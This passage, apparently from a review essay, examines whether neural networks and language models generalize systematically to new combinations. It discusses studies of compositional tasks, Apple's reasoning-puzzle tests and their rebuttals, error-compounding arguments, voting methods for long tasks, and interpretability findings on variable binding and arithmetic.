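Lake and Baroni gave people the same kind of puzzle without any training, and reported that their network matched human performance while GPT-4 got only 58% right. The network that performed best in the comparison with people had also trained on people's answers, so its resemblance to them is not very surprising. Another version trained only on correct answers, and Lake and Baroni described it as perfectly systematic. They concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but that depends partly on whether behaviour alone can meet it.

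In June 2026, Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined the version trained on correct answers. They used Lake and Baroni's program to generate 100 new queries, kept the examples the same, and tried every way of assigning the words to the colours. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

One of the queries it failed under many assignments was of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", with blue as the colour that had appeared only on its own. The steps are:

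- "red surround blue" gives red, blue, red
- "blue thrice" gives blue, blue, blue
- "after" puts the second part first: blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red

The network produced this answer 46% of the time. The figure rises to 70% if a second reading, in which "surround" applies to everything after it, is also accepted. The network had succeeded on an almost identical query that Lake and Baroni tested, but their query used only one colour. The correct answer was six discs of that colour, which a network can produce without putting anything in the right order.

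The results also depended on things that should not matter. When yellow was the colour that had appeared only on its own, the network got this query right 16% of the time, compared with 62% for green. Shuffling the order of the examples raised the scores for all six colours.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions. The operations in training had always produced two to eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less accurately towards eight. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. Repeating a colour once is copying it, the same function that Marcus's networks failed to extend to odd numbers. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any operations that produced four discs. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although they had practised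 on shorter and longer lengths.

The re-examination refutes the description of this network as perfectly systematic, and it is a clear case of the generalization claim holding for a modern transformer. It is less conclusive about how the network compares with people, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give people the new tests. They acknowledge that people might behave as the network did, though they strongly doubt it. Some of the 25 queries may well confuse people too, but it is hard to believe that someone could learn to repeat a colour three or five times but not four.

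Their results also show that the method, in its current form, does not meet the standard proposed by Woydt and colleagues, who suggested that a training method could answer Fodor and Pylyshyn if it reliably produced systematic networks. A modest change in the mixture of training languages was enough to produce networks with gaps in their systematicity.

### More data or more varied data

COGS and the 2022 study of pretrained models suggested that model size does not help much with new combinations. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found conditions under which it does help.

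Redhardt and colleagues built families of tasks from a stock of modules, each of which is a set of weights for a small network. Each task combines several modules by adding them together at various strengths. Choosing three of 16 modules, each at one of six strengths, gives about 120,000 possible tasks. They trained an ordinary network, with no special design for combining things, to produce the output from a description of the task and an input. They then tested it on combinations of modules and strengths it had never seen.

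Larger networks and more training tasks improved performance on unseen tasks, and with enough of both, performance became nearly perfect. The number of training tasks a network needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. The result held whether the network received a list of modules, an instruction in words or a few worked examples. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate a whole family of tasks with a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorizing every task takes exponentially more units. They did not prove that training will find the compact solution, and they know of no general conditions that guarantee it.

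The training tasks also had to include every module, and no group of modules could appear only in tasks that left out all the others. If a group is isolated, different families of tasks can produce exactly the same training data, so a network cannot identify the family from the data. Modules that appeared only rarely also caused failures.

SCAN's "jump" test looks very much like a case of isolation, because "jump" never occurs with another word in training. The training examples fit both a language in which "jump" combines like "walk" and one in which it doesn't. People choose the first because of what they already assume about verbs. The 1.2% score therefore shows that the networks lacked this assumption, which matters for a theory of the mind, but it doesn't show that they couldn't learn rules from examples that settle how "jump" combines.

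Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the amount of data from its variety. They trained networks to name two properties of an object in an image, such as its colour and shape. Four colours and four shapes, for example, make 16 combinations. If each colour and each shape appears in two training combinations, the network trains on eight and has to recognize the other eight. Researchers can enlarge the training set by showing the same eight combinations in more positions and at more angles, or by adding new colours, shapes and pairings.

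More images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new ones. More values and more combinations did. With enough variety, the networks came to represent an object as the sum of a contribution from each property. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations for each value are then enough to generalize perfectly. A simple case shows why:

blue square = blue circle − red circle + red square

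If the network has learned the three combinations on the right, the fourth follows by arithmetic.

The researchers used the test itself to choose the best version of each network, which favoured the networks, but the networks still did poorly when variety was low. Real data often has this problem. In LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions widely used to train vision models, most pairs of common adjectives and nouns never occur. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple", for example, are rare or absent.

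*COGITAO* seems at first to contradict Redhardt and colleagues. Its networks receive a grid of coloured objects and codes for how to change them, such as "rotate" and then "move up". In one experiment, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained networks on three transformations and nearly all their pairs, then tested them on a pair they had left out. The best network got 81% right on the familiar tasks and 0.1% on the new one. Increasing the training set from 100,000 examples to a million did not help, and neither did enlarging the network from 1 million weights to 25 million. In one run with a million examples, 73% of the answers to the new task matched the correct result of a familiar sequence of transformations, so the network was mostly applying sequences from its training instead of the new one.

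But each of these experiments used only three of the program's 28 transformations. The extra examples applied the same few sequences to more objects, which did not help in Uselis and colleagues' study either. In an easier version that used only movements in different directions, the networks did better, getting 30% to 51% of the new combinations right. Nobody has yet trained networks on most of the 28 transformations and many hundreds of their pairs. If accuracy on new pairs still stayed near zero, that would be strong evidence against the view that the networks failed because their training lacked variety.

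Whether the scaling claim holds depends heavily on what "more data" means. In these experiments, more examples of the same combinations have helped little, and larger networks have helped mainly when the tasks were also highly varied. As language models grew, the amount and variety of their training text increased together.

### From small networks to frontier models

Redhardt and colleagues' networks had no symbolic components or special design, so their success refutes the general claim that ordinary networks cannot generalize to new combinations. The failures support much narrower conclusions. When *COGITAO* tested the effect of size, its largest networks had 25 million weights, while GPT-3, released in 2020, had 7,000 times as many and far more varied training. Most of the networks in these experiments also had to answer immediately, whereas reasoning models can work through intermediate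 steps first.

Small experiments are better than tests of frontier models at identifying causes, because researchers know exactly which combinations were missing from training and can add or remove one thing and train the network again. They usually don't know what was in a frontier model's training data or how often it appeared. But the small experiments do suggest predictions about large models. If failures depend on which combinations the training data covers, large models should fail most often on combinations that are rare in that data, even when each part is common, and they should fail less often as training covers more combinations.

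Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues ran a small test for the same pattern in larger models. They gave several models five worked examples from *COGITAO* and then a new grid, with 50 prompts for each type of task. When the prompts named the transformations, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 and 35 of the 50 tasks in two tests where the examples included the required pair, but only 14 and 11 where they did not. OpenAI's o3 fell from 19 and 18 to 4 and 0. Newer models have since replaced both. Gemini 3 Pro also solved 24 of 50 tasks with three transformations in a row, more than it solved with unfamiliar pairs, so sequence length cannot have been the main difficulty. The test doesn't show whether rarity in training was the cause, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar grids the models were trained on.

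## Tests of language models on altered problems and longer puzzles

Researchers outside the companies that train large language models cannot leave particular combinations out of the training data, but they can change problems that a model already solves. Some change details that should not affect the answer, such as names or irrelevant remarks, to test whether the model depends on familiar wording. Others make a puzzle longer under the same rules, to test whether the model can keep applying them.

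### Changing details that should not matter

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried the first approach in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Every model did worse when the numbers changed, though the best ones lost very little. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model.

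Jia and Liang had caused similar failures in 2017 by inserting irrelevant sentences into passages, so the result supports Marcus's claim about reliability. It is weaker evidence that the models could not reason, because nearly every number in a school problem matters and some pupils would probably subtract the small kiwis too.

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how likely the correct answer was as text. They asked it to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The procedure is the same whatever the message is, but GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely piece of English and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this effect because developers train language models to predict likely text, which makes it a good example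 of a novel prediction. When they tested o1-preview in 2024, it did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the right answer was a likely one.

Newer models have replaced all of these. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on problems that a program generates afresh each time, so no model can have memorized the answers. The program also checks that each problem has a solution and that the solution fits within the model's output limit. On the ten hardest types of problem, which include Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56%. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by about 17% when it had no tools, such as a way to run code. Leading models of 2025 therefore had trouble with hard problems they had not seen, but the results don't show how much a changed detail matters, because there is no familiar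 version of each problem for comparison.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 another Apple team, again including Mirzadeh, published the best-known test with longer puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025). They gave reasoning models four puzzles and increased the size N of each until the models failed.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Size at which accuracy fell to about zero |
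|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Make N red and N blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in line with N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
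| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with N | By 30 blocks |

Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, because all the smaller disks have to be moved twice. To move N disks, one moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it.

The reasoning models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues compared the last two with versions that do not reason at length before answering, making 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones.

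Shojaee and colleagues also measured how much the models reasoned by counting the tokens, or words and pieces of words, that they wrote before answering. The models wrote more tokens as the puzzles grew, but fewer as the puzzles approached the size at which the models began to fail, even though most models were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues saw this drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning models.

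When the prompt included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. This is striking for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move. It means less for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm supplied was a search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model following it would still have had to find the solution.

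In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus took the result as support for the argument he had been making since 1998, but he conceded that networks now do somewhat better at going beyond their training.

### Impossible crossings and a joke that went viral

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply made three main objections.

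One problem was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three people, at most five pairs can get across, but Shojaee and colleagues tested puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every attempt as a failure. Counting these attempts breaks the rule that a failure is evidence of a missing ability only if a system with that ability would probably have passed.

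Another possible explanation was that the models ran out of room to write the answer. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. But the models failed at about eight disks, where a solution takes only about 2,600. In the second version of his reply, Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before the limit and suggested that they chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

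Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. In the few trials Lawsen ran, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The program is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have memorized it. But it works for any number of disks, so a model that can write it has the general rule in some form, and its failure to list the moves must have another cause.

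Lawsen later said he had "intended" the reply "as obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg 2025), and The Decoder reported that he called it a joke full of errors. Marcus emphasized this, but an objection in the reply could still be correct. Apple's revised paper left out the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a more serious reply, *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. According to The Decoder, he thought the models were sensible to reason less, since they recognized that writing out thousands of moves would probably lead to mistakes and looked for alternatives. He also asked why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that usually come with it. Shojaee and colleagues answered that a teacher can't learn what a student understands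 from a mathematics exam if software does the work. Testing a model with its tools is the right way to judge how useful a product is, but Apple's standard of testing without them matters more for the critics' claim about generalization, because it shows what a network can do by itself.

### Apple's answer and a second test

Some critics blamed the failures on chance. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many opportunities to pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, so that it always chose the most likely token. It still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks. With the usual randomness it did slightly better, solving 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and failing at nine. Randomness helped much more in Blocks World, where the model solved 44% of the four-block puzzles with it and none without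 it.

This shows that choosing tokens at random was not the main cause of the errors. They may still have been only occasional slips, because the most likely token can also be wrong. A model that always picks the most likely token may still get one move in a hundred wrong, and a single wrong move makes the whole solution wrong.

In July 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by the Spanish group of Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had the model attempt the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with a new prompt for each group of moves. The model no longer had to produce the whole solution in one answer, but it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops. Output limits therefore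 cannot explain all the failures on this puzzle.

The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles with solutions, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes 2 × 99 − 1 = 197 crossings, but the method is simple. One pair stays with the boat and takes the other pairs over one at a time. Nobody leaves their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken. The model had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, and Apple's tests had changed length and difficulty together.

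### How small errors add up

Yann LeCun has used a simple calculation to argue that language models have no long-term future. Such models are "autoregressive", which means that they write one token at a time and treat everything written so far as given. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

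P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun said again in September 2025 that autoregressive language models are doomed, and that they cannot be made factual or controllable.

The same formula works for moves in a puzzle. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks takes 1,023 moves. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right, the probability that it gets them all right is:

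0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36

The table gives the probability of a perfect solution at other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | practically 0 |
| 99.9999% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 35% |

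The top row looks much like Apple's result. A model with a 1% chance of a mistake on each move, whatever the size of the puzzle, will solve most puzzles with five disks and almost none with nine, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Half of its attempts would go wrong within 69 moves, whether the puzzle needed 255 moves or 1,023. This is consistent with the finding by Shojaee and colleagues that first mistakes with 10 disks typically came within about 100 moves.

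But the calculation doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12, so its error rate seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle. A constant, low error rate also can't explain mistakes at the fourth move of River Crossing, or why the models reasoned less about larger puzzles.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists the assumptions behind LeCun's formula: errors are equally likely at every step, they are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Each assumption makes a large difference. Suppose a model uses the right procedure and makes no mistakes in nine attempts out of ten, and in the tenth uses a poor procedure and gets 1% of moves wrong. On average it still gets 99.9% of moves right, but it solves the 10-disk puzzle 90% of the time instead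 of the 36% the formula gives. If errors are independent and occur at the same average rate, but the model corrects nine out of ten of them, it also succeeds about 90% of the time.

Reasoning models can do this kind of repair, because a mistake in their working does no harm if they correct it before the final answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text, which is hard to reconcile with errors accumulating steadily. So the formula correctly shows how accurate each step has to be if nothing corrects the mistakes, but it does not show that language models are bound to fail.

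### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned LeCun's argument around. Under the same assumptions, the longest task that a model with accuracy p completes half the time has this many steps:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, 6,931. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be barely noticeable on a test made of short questions, but it makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long.

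To measure execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or recall from training. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they had to answer immediately, the accuracy of even the best model in the first group, which had 32 billion weights, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though both could do a single step almost perfectly.

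Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate. To test whether the models were affected by their own mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The higher that share, the worse the models did on turn 100, including models with over 200 billion weights. A network trained to continue text plausibly may well add another mistake to a text full of them.

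Reasoning models did not have this weakness. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and found the largest number of words whose values they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which answered immediately, could handle no more than six. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, handled over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If uncorrected slips were the only cause of failure, GPT-5's result would imply about one slip in every 10,000 steps.

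These results count against the strong version of the scaling claim, because larger models and longer reasoning both let networks complete longer tasks. They also fit the theorems about written steps. But one weakness persisted in larger models and disappeared only in models trained to reason, which supports Marcus's narrower point that size alone would not be enough. Sinha and colleagues note that adding numbers is simple and that real work has many more sources of error.

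Other researchers have looked for the cause of the slips. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks drops suddenly between 10 and 300 items, far fewer than the models can take in. It attributes the drop to errors that make one another more likely. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) traces errors to attention, which has trouble selecting the right token among many similar ones. Its formula for error rates matched measurements on several tasks, including some where the prompt contained the algorithm. Neither explanation requires a sudden collapse of reasoning.

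### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, researchers at the company Cognizant and the University of Texas used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The model, GPT-4.1 mini, is small and does not reason at length. The researchers asked it for one move at a time, and each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the new position.

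At each step, they asked the same question repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. They threw away answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these were wrong more often. If the model is right with probability p, and in the worst case all its wrong answers agree, the probability that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is:

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

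With p at 0.999, a lead of one vote is the same as no voting, and the chance of completing all the moves is almost zero. A lead of two reduces errors to about one in a million steps, which gives a 35% chance of success. With a lead of three, errors fall to about one in a billion and the chance rises to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even very long tasks need few extra votes.

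The run contained no mistakes, which refutes the idea that a language model's small error rate must ruin any sufficiently long task. It doesn't show that the model could have solved the puzzle alone, because people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and an ordinary program passed on the positions and counted the votes. A defender of the hybrid claim could reasonably cite that program, as well as robots that solve the same puzzle with a symbolic planner.

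Voting also requires errors to be mostly independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1 mini got no position wrong in both. During the full solution, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

### Moves that a model keeps getting wrong

In the Checker Jumping puzzle, models' errors are not independent. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for the puzzle and asked for one move at a time. The models had almost no trouble with most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time.

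Voting lowers accuracy on moves where a model usually makes the same mistake. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, waiting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right move only 23% of the time, and waiting for a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour in every run and with 16 in 96% of runs, but never with 15 or 17.

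Pushkin and Abbé found a partial remedy. When the votes on a move disagreed, they had the model write out a sequence of eight moves from the current position and another from the position before it, and took the votes from these sequences. A bad move often leads to an obvious problem soon afterwards, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour in every run and with 17 in 80% of runs. Meyerson and colleagues had removed context to prevent mistakes, but having too little context had also prevented the model from recovering from them.

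### Failures of understanding, of execution and of the test

The test was flawed for River Crossing with six or more pairs, and would have been for the Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks, where a complete answer exceeds the output limit. Results at those sizes are not evidence about reasoning.

Most of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi were errors in carrying out the steps. Models could write a program that solves the puzzle, and a small model made a million correct moves when it had the strategy and a way to correct errors. The failures on running totals were also execution errors, since the models could do each step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures with eight or more disks are harder to classify. It had to work out how to continue from positions in the middle of a solution, and when two copies of it kept returning to the same positions through legal moves, they were no longer following the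 strategy.

The clearest failures of understanding came on short problems. River Crossing with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, so neither the length of the solution nor an accumulation of small errors can explain why the models of early 2025 failed. Models that subtracted the small kiwis misunderstood the question. The drop in reasoning on larger puzzles could be a sensible decision to stop or a failure to find a way to continue, and token counts cannot distinguish the two.

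GPT-5.2's errors on particular checker moves do not fit neatly into any of these categories. It had the correct strategy available and applied it almost everywhere, but repeatedly misapplied it in a few positions. The difficult positions were largely different for each model, so a user could not predict them from the puzzle's rules or another model's record. This is good evidence for the reliability claim, which is partly about whether people can anticipate errors, and it matters for agents that carry out long tasks unsupervised.

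## Evidence from inside the networks

GPT-5.2 moved most of the checkers correctly but kept getting a few positions wrong. Its answers alone cannot show what method it used, because two networks can give the same answers by different methods and may differ only on inputs that nobody has tried.

Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural from representational systematicity. A network is behaviourally systematic if it handles new combinations of what it has learned, and representationally systematic if its internal representations have reusable parts that it can recombine. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations, but most tests measure behaviour. Success on a test does not always show which representations produced it. Some animals, for example, passed a test of "same" and "different" just by reacting to how varied the items were. Failure is ambiguous too, because one part of a network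 may represent a problem systematically while a later part introduces the error.

Vegner and colleagues also describe a transformer that Vafa and others trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but the map implied by its routes contained streets that do not exist. When Vafa's team forced it to take detours, it often failed to find a valid route.

### Decoding and intervening

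The simplest way to look for a quantity inside a network is to decode it. Researchers record the activations a₁ to aₙ while the network processes many inputs. They then fit a separate set of weights that estimates the quantity from those activations:

estimate = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

The network's own weights stay the same. If the estimates are accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the quantity.

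Decoding information from a network does not show that the network uses it. A network that judges whether a number is above 50 has to take in the whole number, so a decoder could probably tell from its early layers whether the number is odd, which is irrelevant to the answer. According to Vegner and colleagues, decoders can even recover properties that occur at random in the data. They also cite an experiment by Kobayashi and others in which a decoder could recover the hidden variables behind each problem, but the transformer still failed on new kinds of problem. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

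A stronger method is to change the activity and see what happens:

1. State an algorithm that the network might be using, and say where its intermediate results should be.
2. Run the network on two inputs for which one of those results differs.
3. Copy the relevant activity from the second run into the first, and leave everything else alone.
4. Check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

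This is a more severe test than decoding, because replacing activity that the network ignores would leave the output unchanged.

### Learning to follow a chain of variables

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) applied this method to a task that requires variable binding. Each input was a 17-line program. Each of the first 16 lines assigned a letter either a digit or the value of another letter, and the network had to give the value of the letter named in the last line. If the program contains "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" and the last line names z, the network has to trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8. The chains had one to four steps, and other lines were distractions.

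Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on 450,000 such programs. It learned in three phases:

| Phase | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| First 800 training steps | About 12% | Answered with a digit, more or less at random |
| Steps 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56% | Mostly gave the digit from the first or second line |
| From step 34,000 | Over 99% | Followed the chain |

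The shortcut in the second phase worked so often because long chains tended to start near the top of the program.

Wu and colleagues investigated how the trained network reached its answers by changing the digit at the start of a chain, say from 8 to 3, and copying activity from the altered run into the original one. If the copied activity carried the digit towards the answer, the network should print 3. The places where this worked formed a trail through the program, from the 8 to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the question. One attention head took part in the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reused an operation instead of learning each step separately.

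They also found 10 directions in the activity that held the digit and 26 that held the letter's name. When they swapped only the digit directions, the answer changed as predicted 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the letter-name directions.

However, the network kept its old shortcut. If the answer was on the first line, an early layer usually still sent that digit straight to the end, and the network followed the chain only when the shortcut would have failed. The explanation is also incomplete, because the computation could be traced only partway through chains of four steps.

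This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce variable binding. It provides little evidence for or against the generalization claim, because the same generator produced the training and test programs, using the same letters and the same maximum chain length.

### Abstract roles in a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in a model not trained for the purpose. They gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to infants. Each prompt contained two complete examples of random tokens and a third that lacked its last token. The model supplied the correct last token in 95% of the prompts.

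Yang and colleagues proposed that it did so in three stages. Attention heads in early layers mark each example's last item as a repeat of the first item (A) or of the second (B). Heads in middle layers use the examples to predict which role comes next. Heads in later layers find the token with this role in the unfinished example.

To test the first two stages, they used pairs of prompts like these, shortened here to one example each:

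| | Example | Unfinished part | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt (ABA) | cup lamp cup | fork door | fork |
| Second prompt (ABB) | lamp cup cup | door fork | fork |

Both examples end in "cup", and both answers are "fork". If the researchers copy activity from the second prompt into the first and that activity stands for a particular word, the answer should still be "fork". If it stands for the role "repeat of the second item", "door" should become more likely, because it is the second item in the unfinished part of the first prompt. A small number of heads in early and middle layers had the second effect. When Yang and colleagues disabled the most important heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling unimportant heads in the same layers had no comparable effect until almost all the model's heads were off.

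The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the activity in the first two stages still contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The interventions covered just 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they explain only its successes on one simple task.

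### What makes such mechanisms appear

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on the same patterns to see when the networks develop abstract roles. They changed the activity representing one pattern into the activity for the other and measured the "flip rate", which is how often the network then gave the answer the other pattern required.

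| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 tokens | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, two patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, ten patterns | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Every token free to take either role | 98% |
| Every token always in the same role | Near 0% |

The last two rows show why Vegner and colleagues' distinction matters. Both sets of networks did almost perfectly on ordinary test questions. But if a token always had the same role in training, a network could memorize that role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, though those with larger vocabularies still succeeded. Some networks with small vocabularies also developed abstract roles if training continued long after they had reached high accuracy.

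Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and finally attention. A plain feedforward network, much closer to the ones Marcus criticized in 1998, still reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. This result agrees with Uselis and colleagues' finding that variety in the data determines whether networks generalize to new combinations. It does not overturn Marcus's argument about features absent from training, because the test used the same vocabulary as the training data.

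The small transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama3-70B. They applied the pattern differently, and Li and Webb do not know how the feedforward network represents the roles.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

The evidence for symbolic processing is much weaker in arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave language models short problems, such as "226 − 68 =", which they had to answer immediately. The main model was Llama3-8B, a smaller relative of the one Yang and colleagues studied.

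Nikankin and colleagues first replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, to find which ones mattered. The model kept 96% of its performance when all the components except these were fixed at their average activity. A decoder could read the answer from the second half of the layers, so they examined the units there. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each of the four arithmetic operations.

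Most of these units responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of answers in that range. If three hypothetical units did the same for even answers, answers ending in 8, and answers from 140 to 165, then 158 would be the only answer that all four made more likely. The model would output 158 even though none of the units performs subtraction.

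Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important units to patterns of this kind. When they switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29%, from an initial 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Wrong answers came from the units giving the correct answer slightly less support in total, not from a shortage of relevant units.

The researchers chose the categories themselves, so a different set might reveal more order. Llama3 reads a number such as 226 as a single token, which rules out working through its digits one by one as children do at school. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), some other studies have found mechanisms that handle individual digits, and there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic. The experiment also doesn't cover reasoning models, which can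 write out each step.

But Nikankin and colleagues found similar results in Llama3-70B, the same model that seems to use abstract roles for ABA patterns. So whether a network processes symbols may depend on the task.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

Even a well-supported explanation may cover very little of what a model does. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mechanism that supplies the recipient's name when a sentence names two people and breaks off just as one gives something to the other. Researchers traced this mechanism in detail, but it fails after small changes in the syntax.

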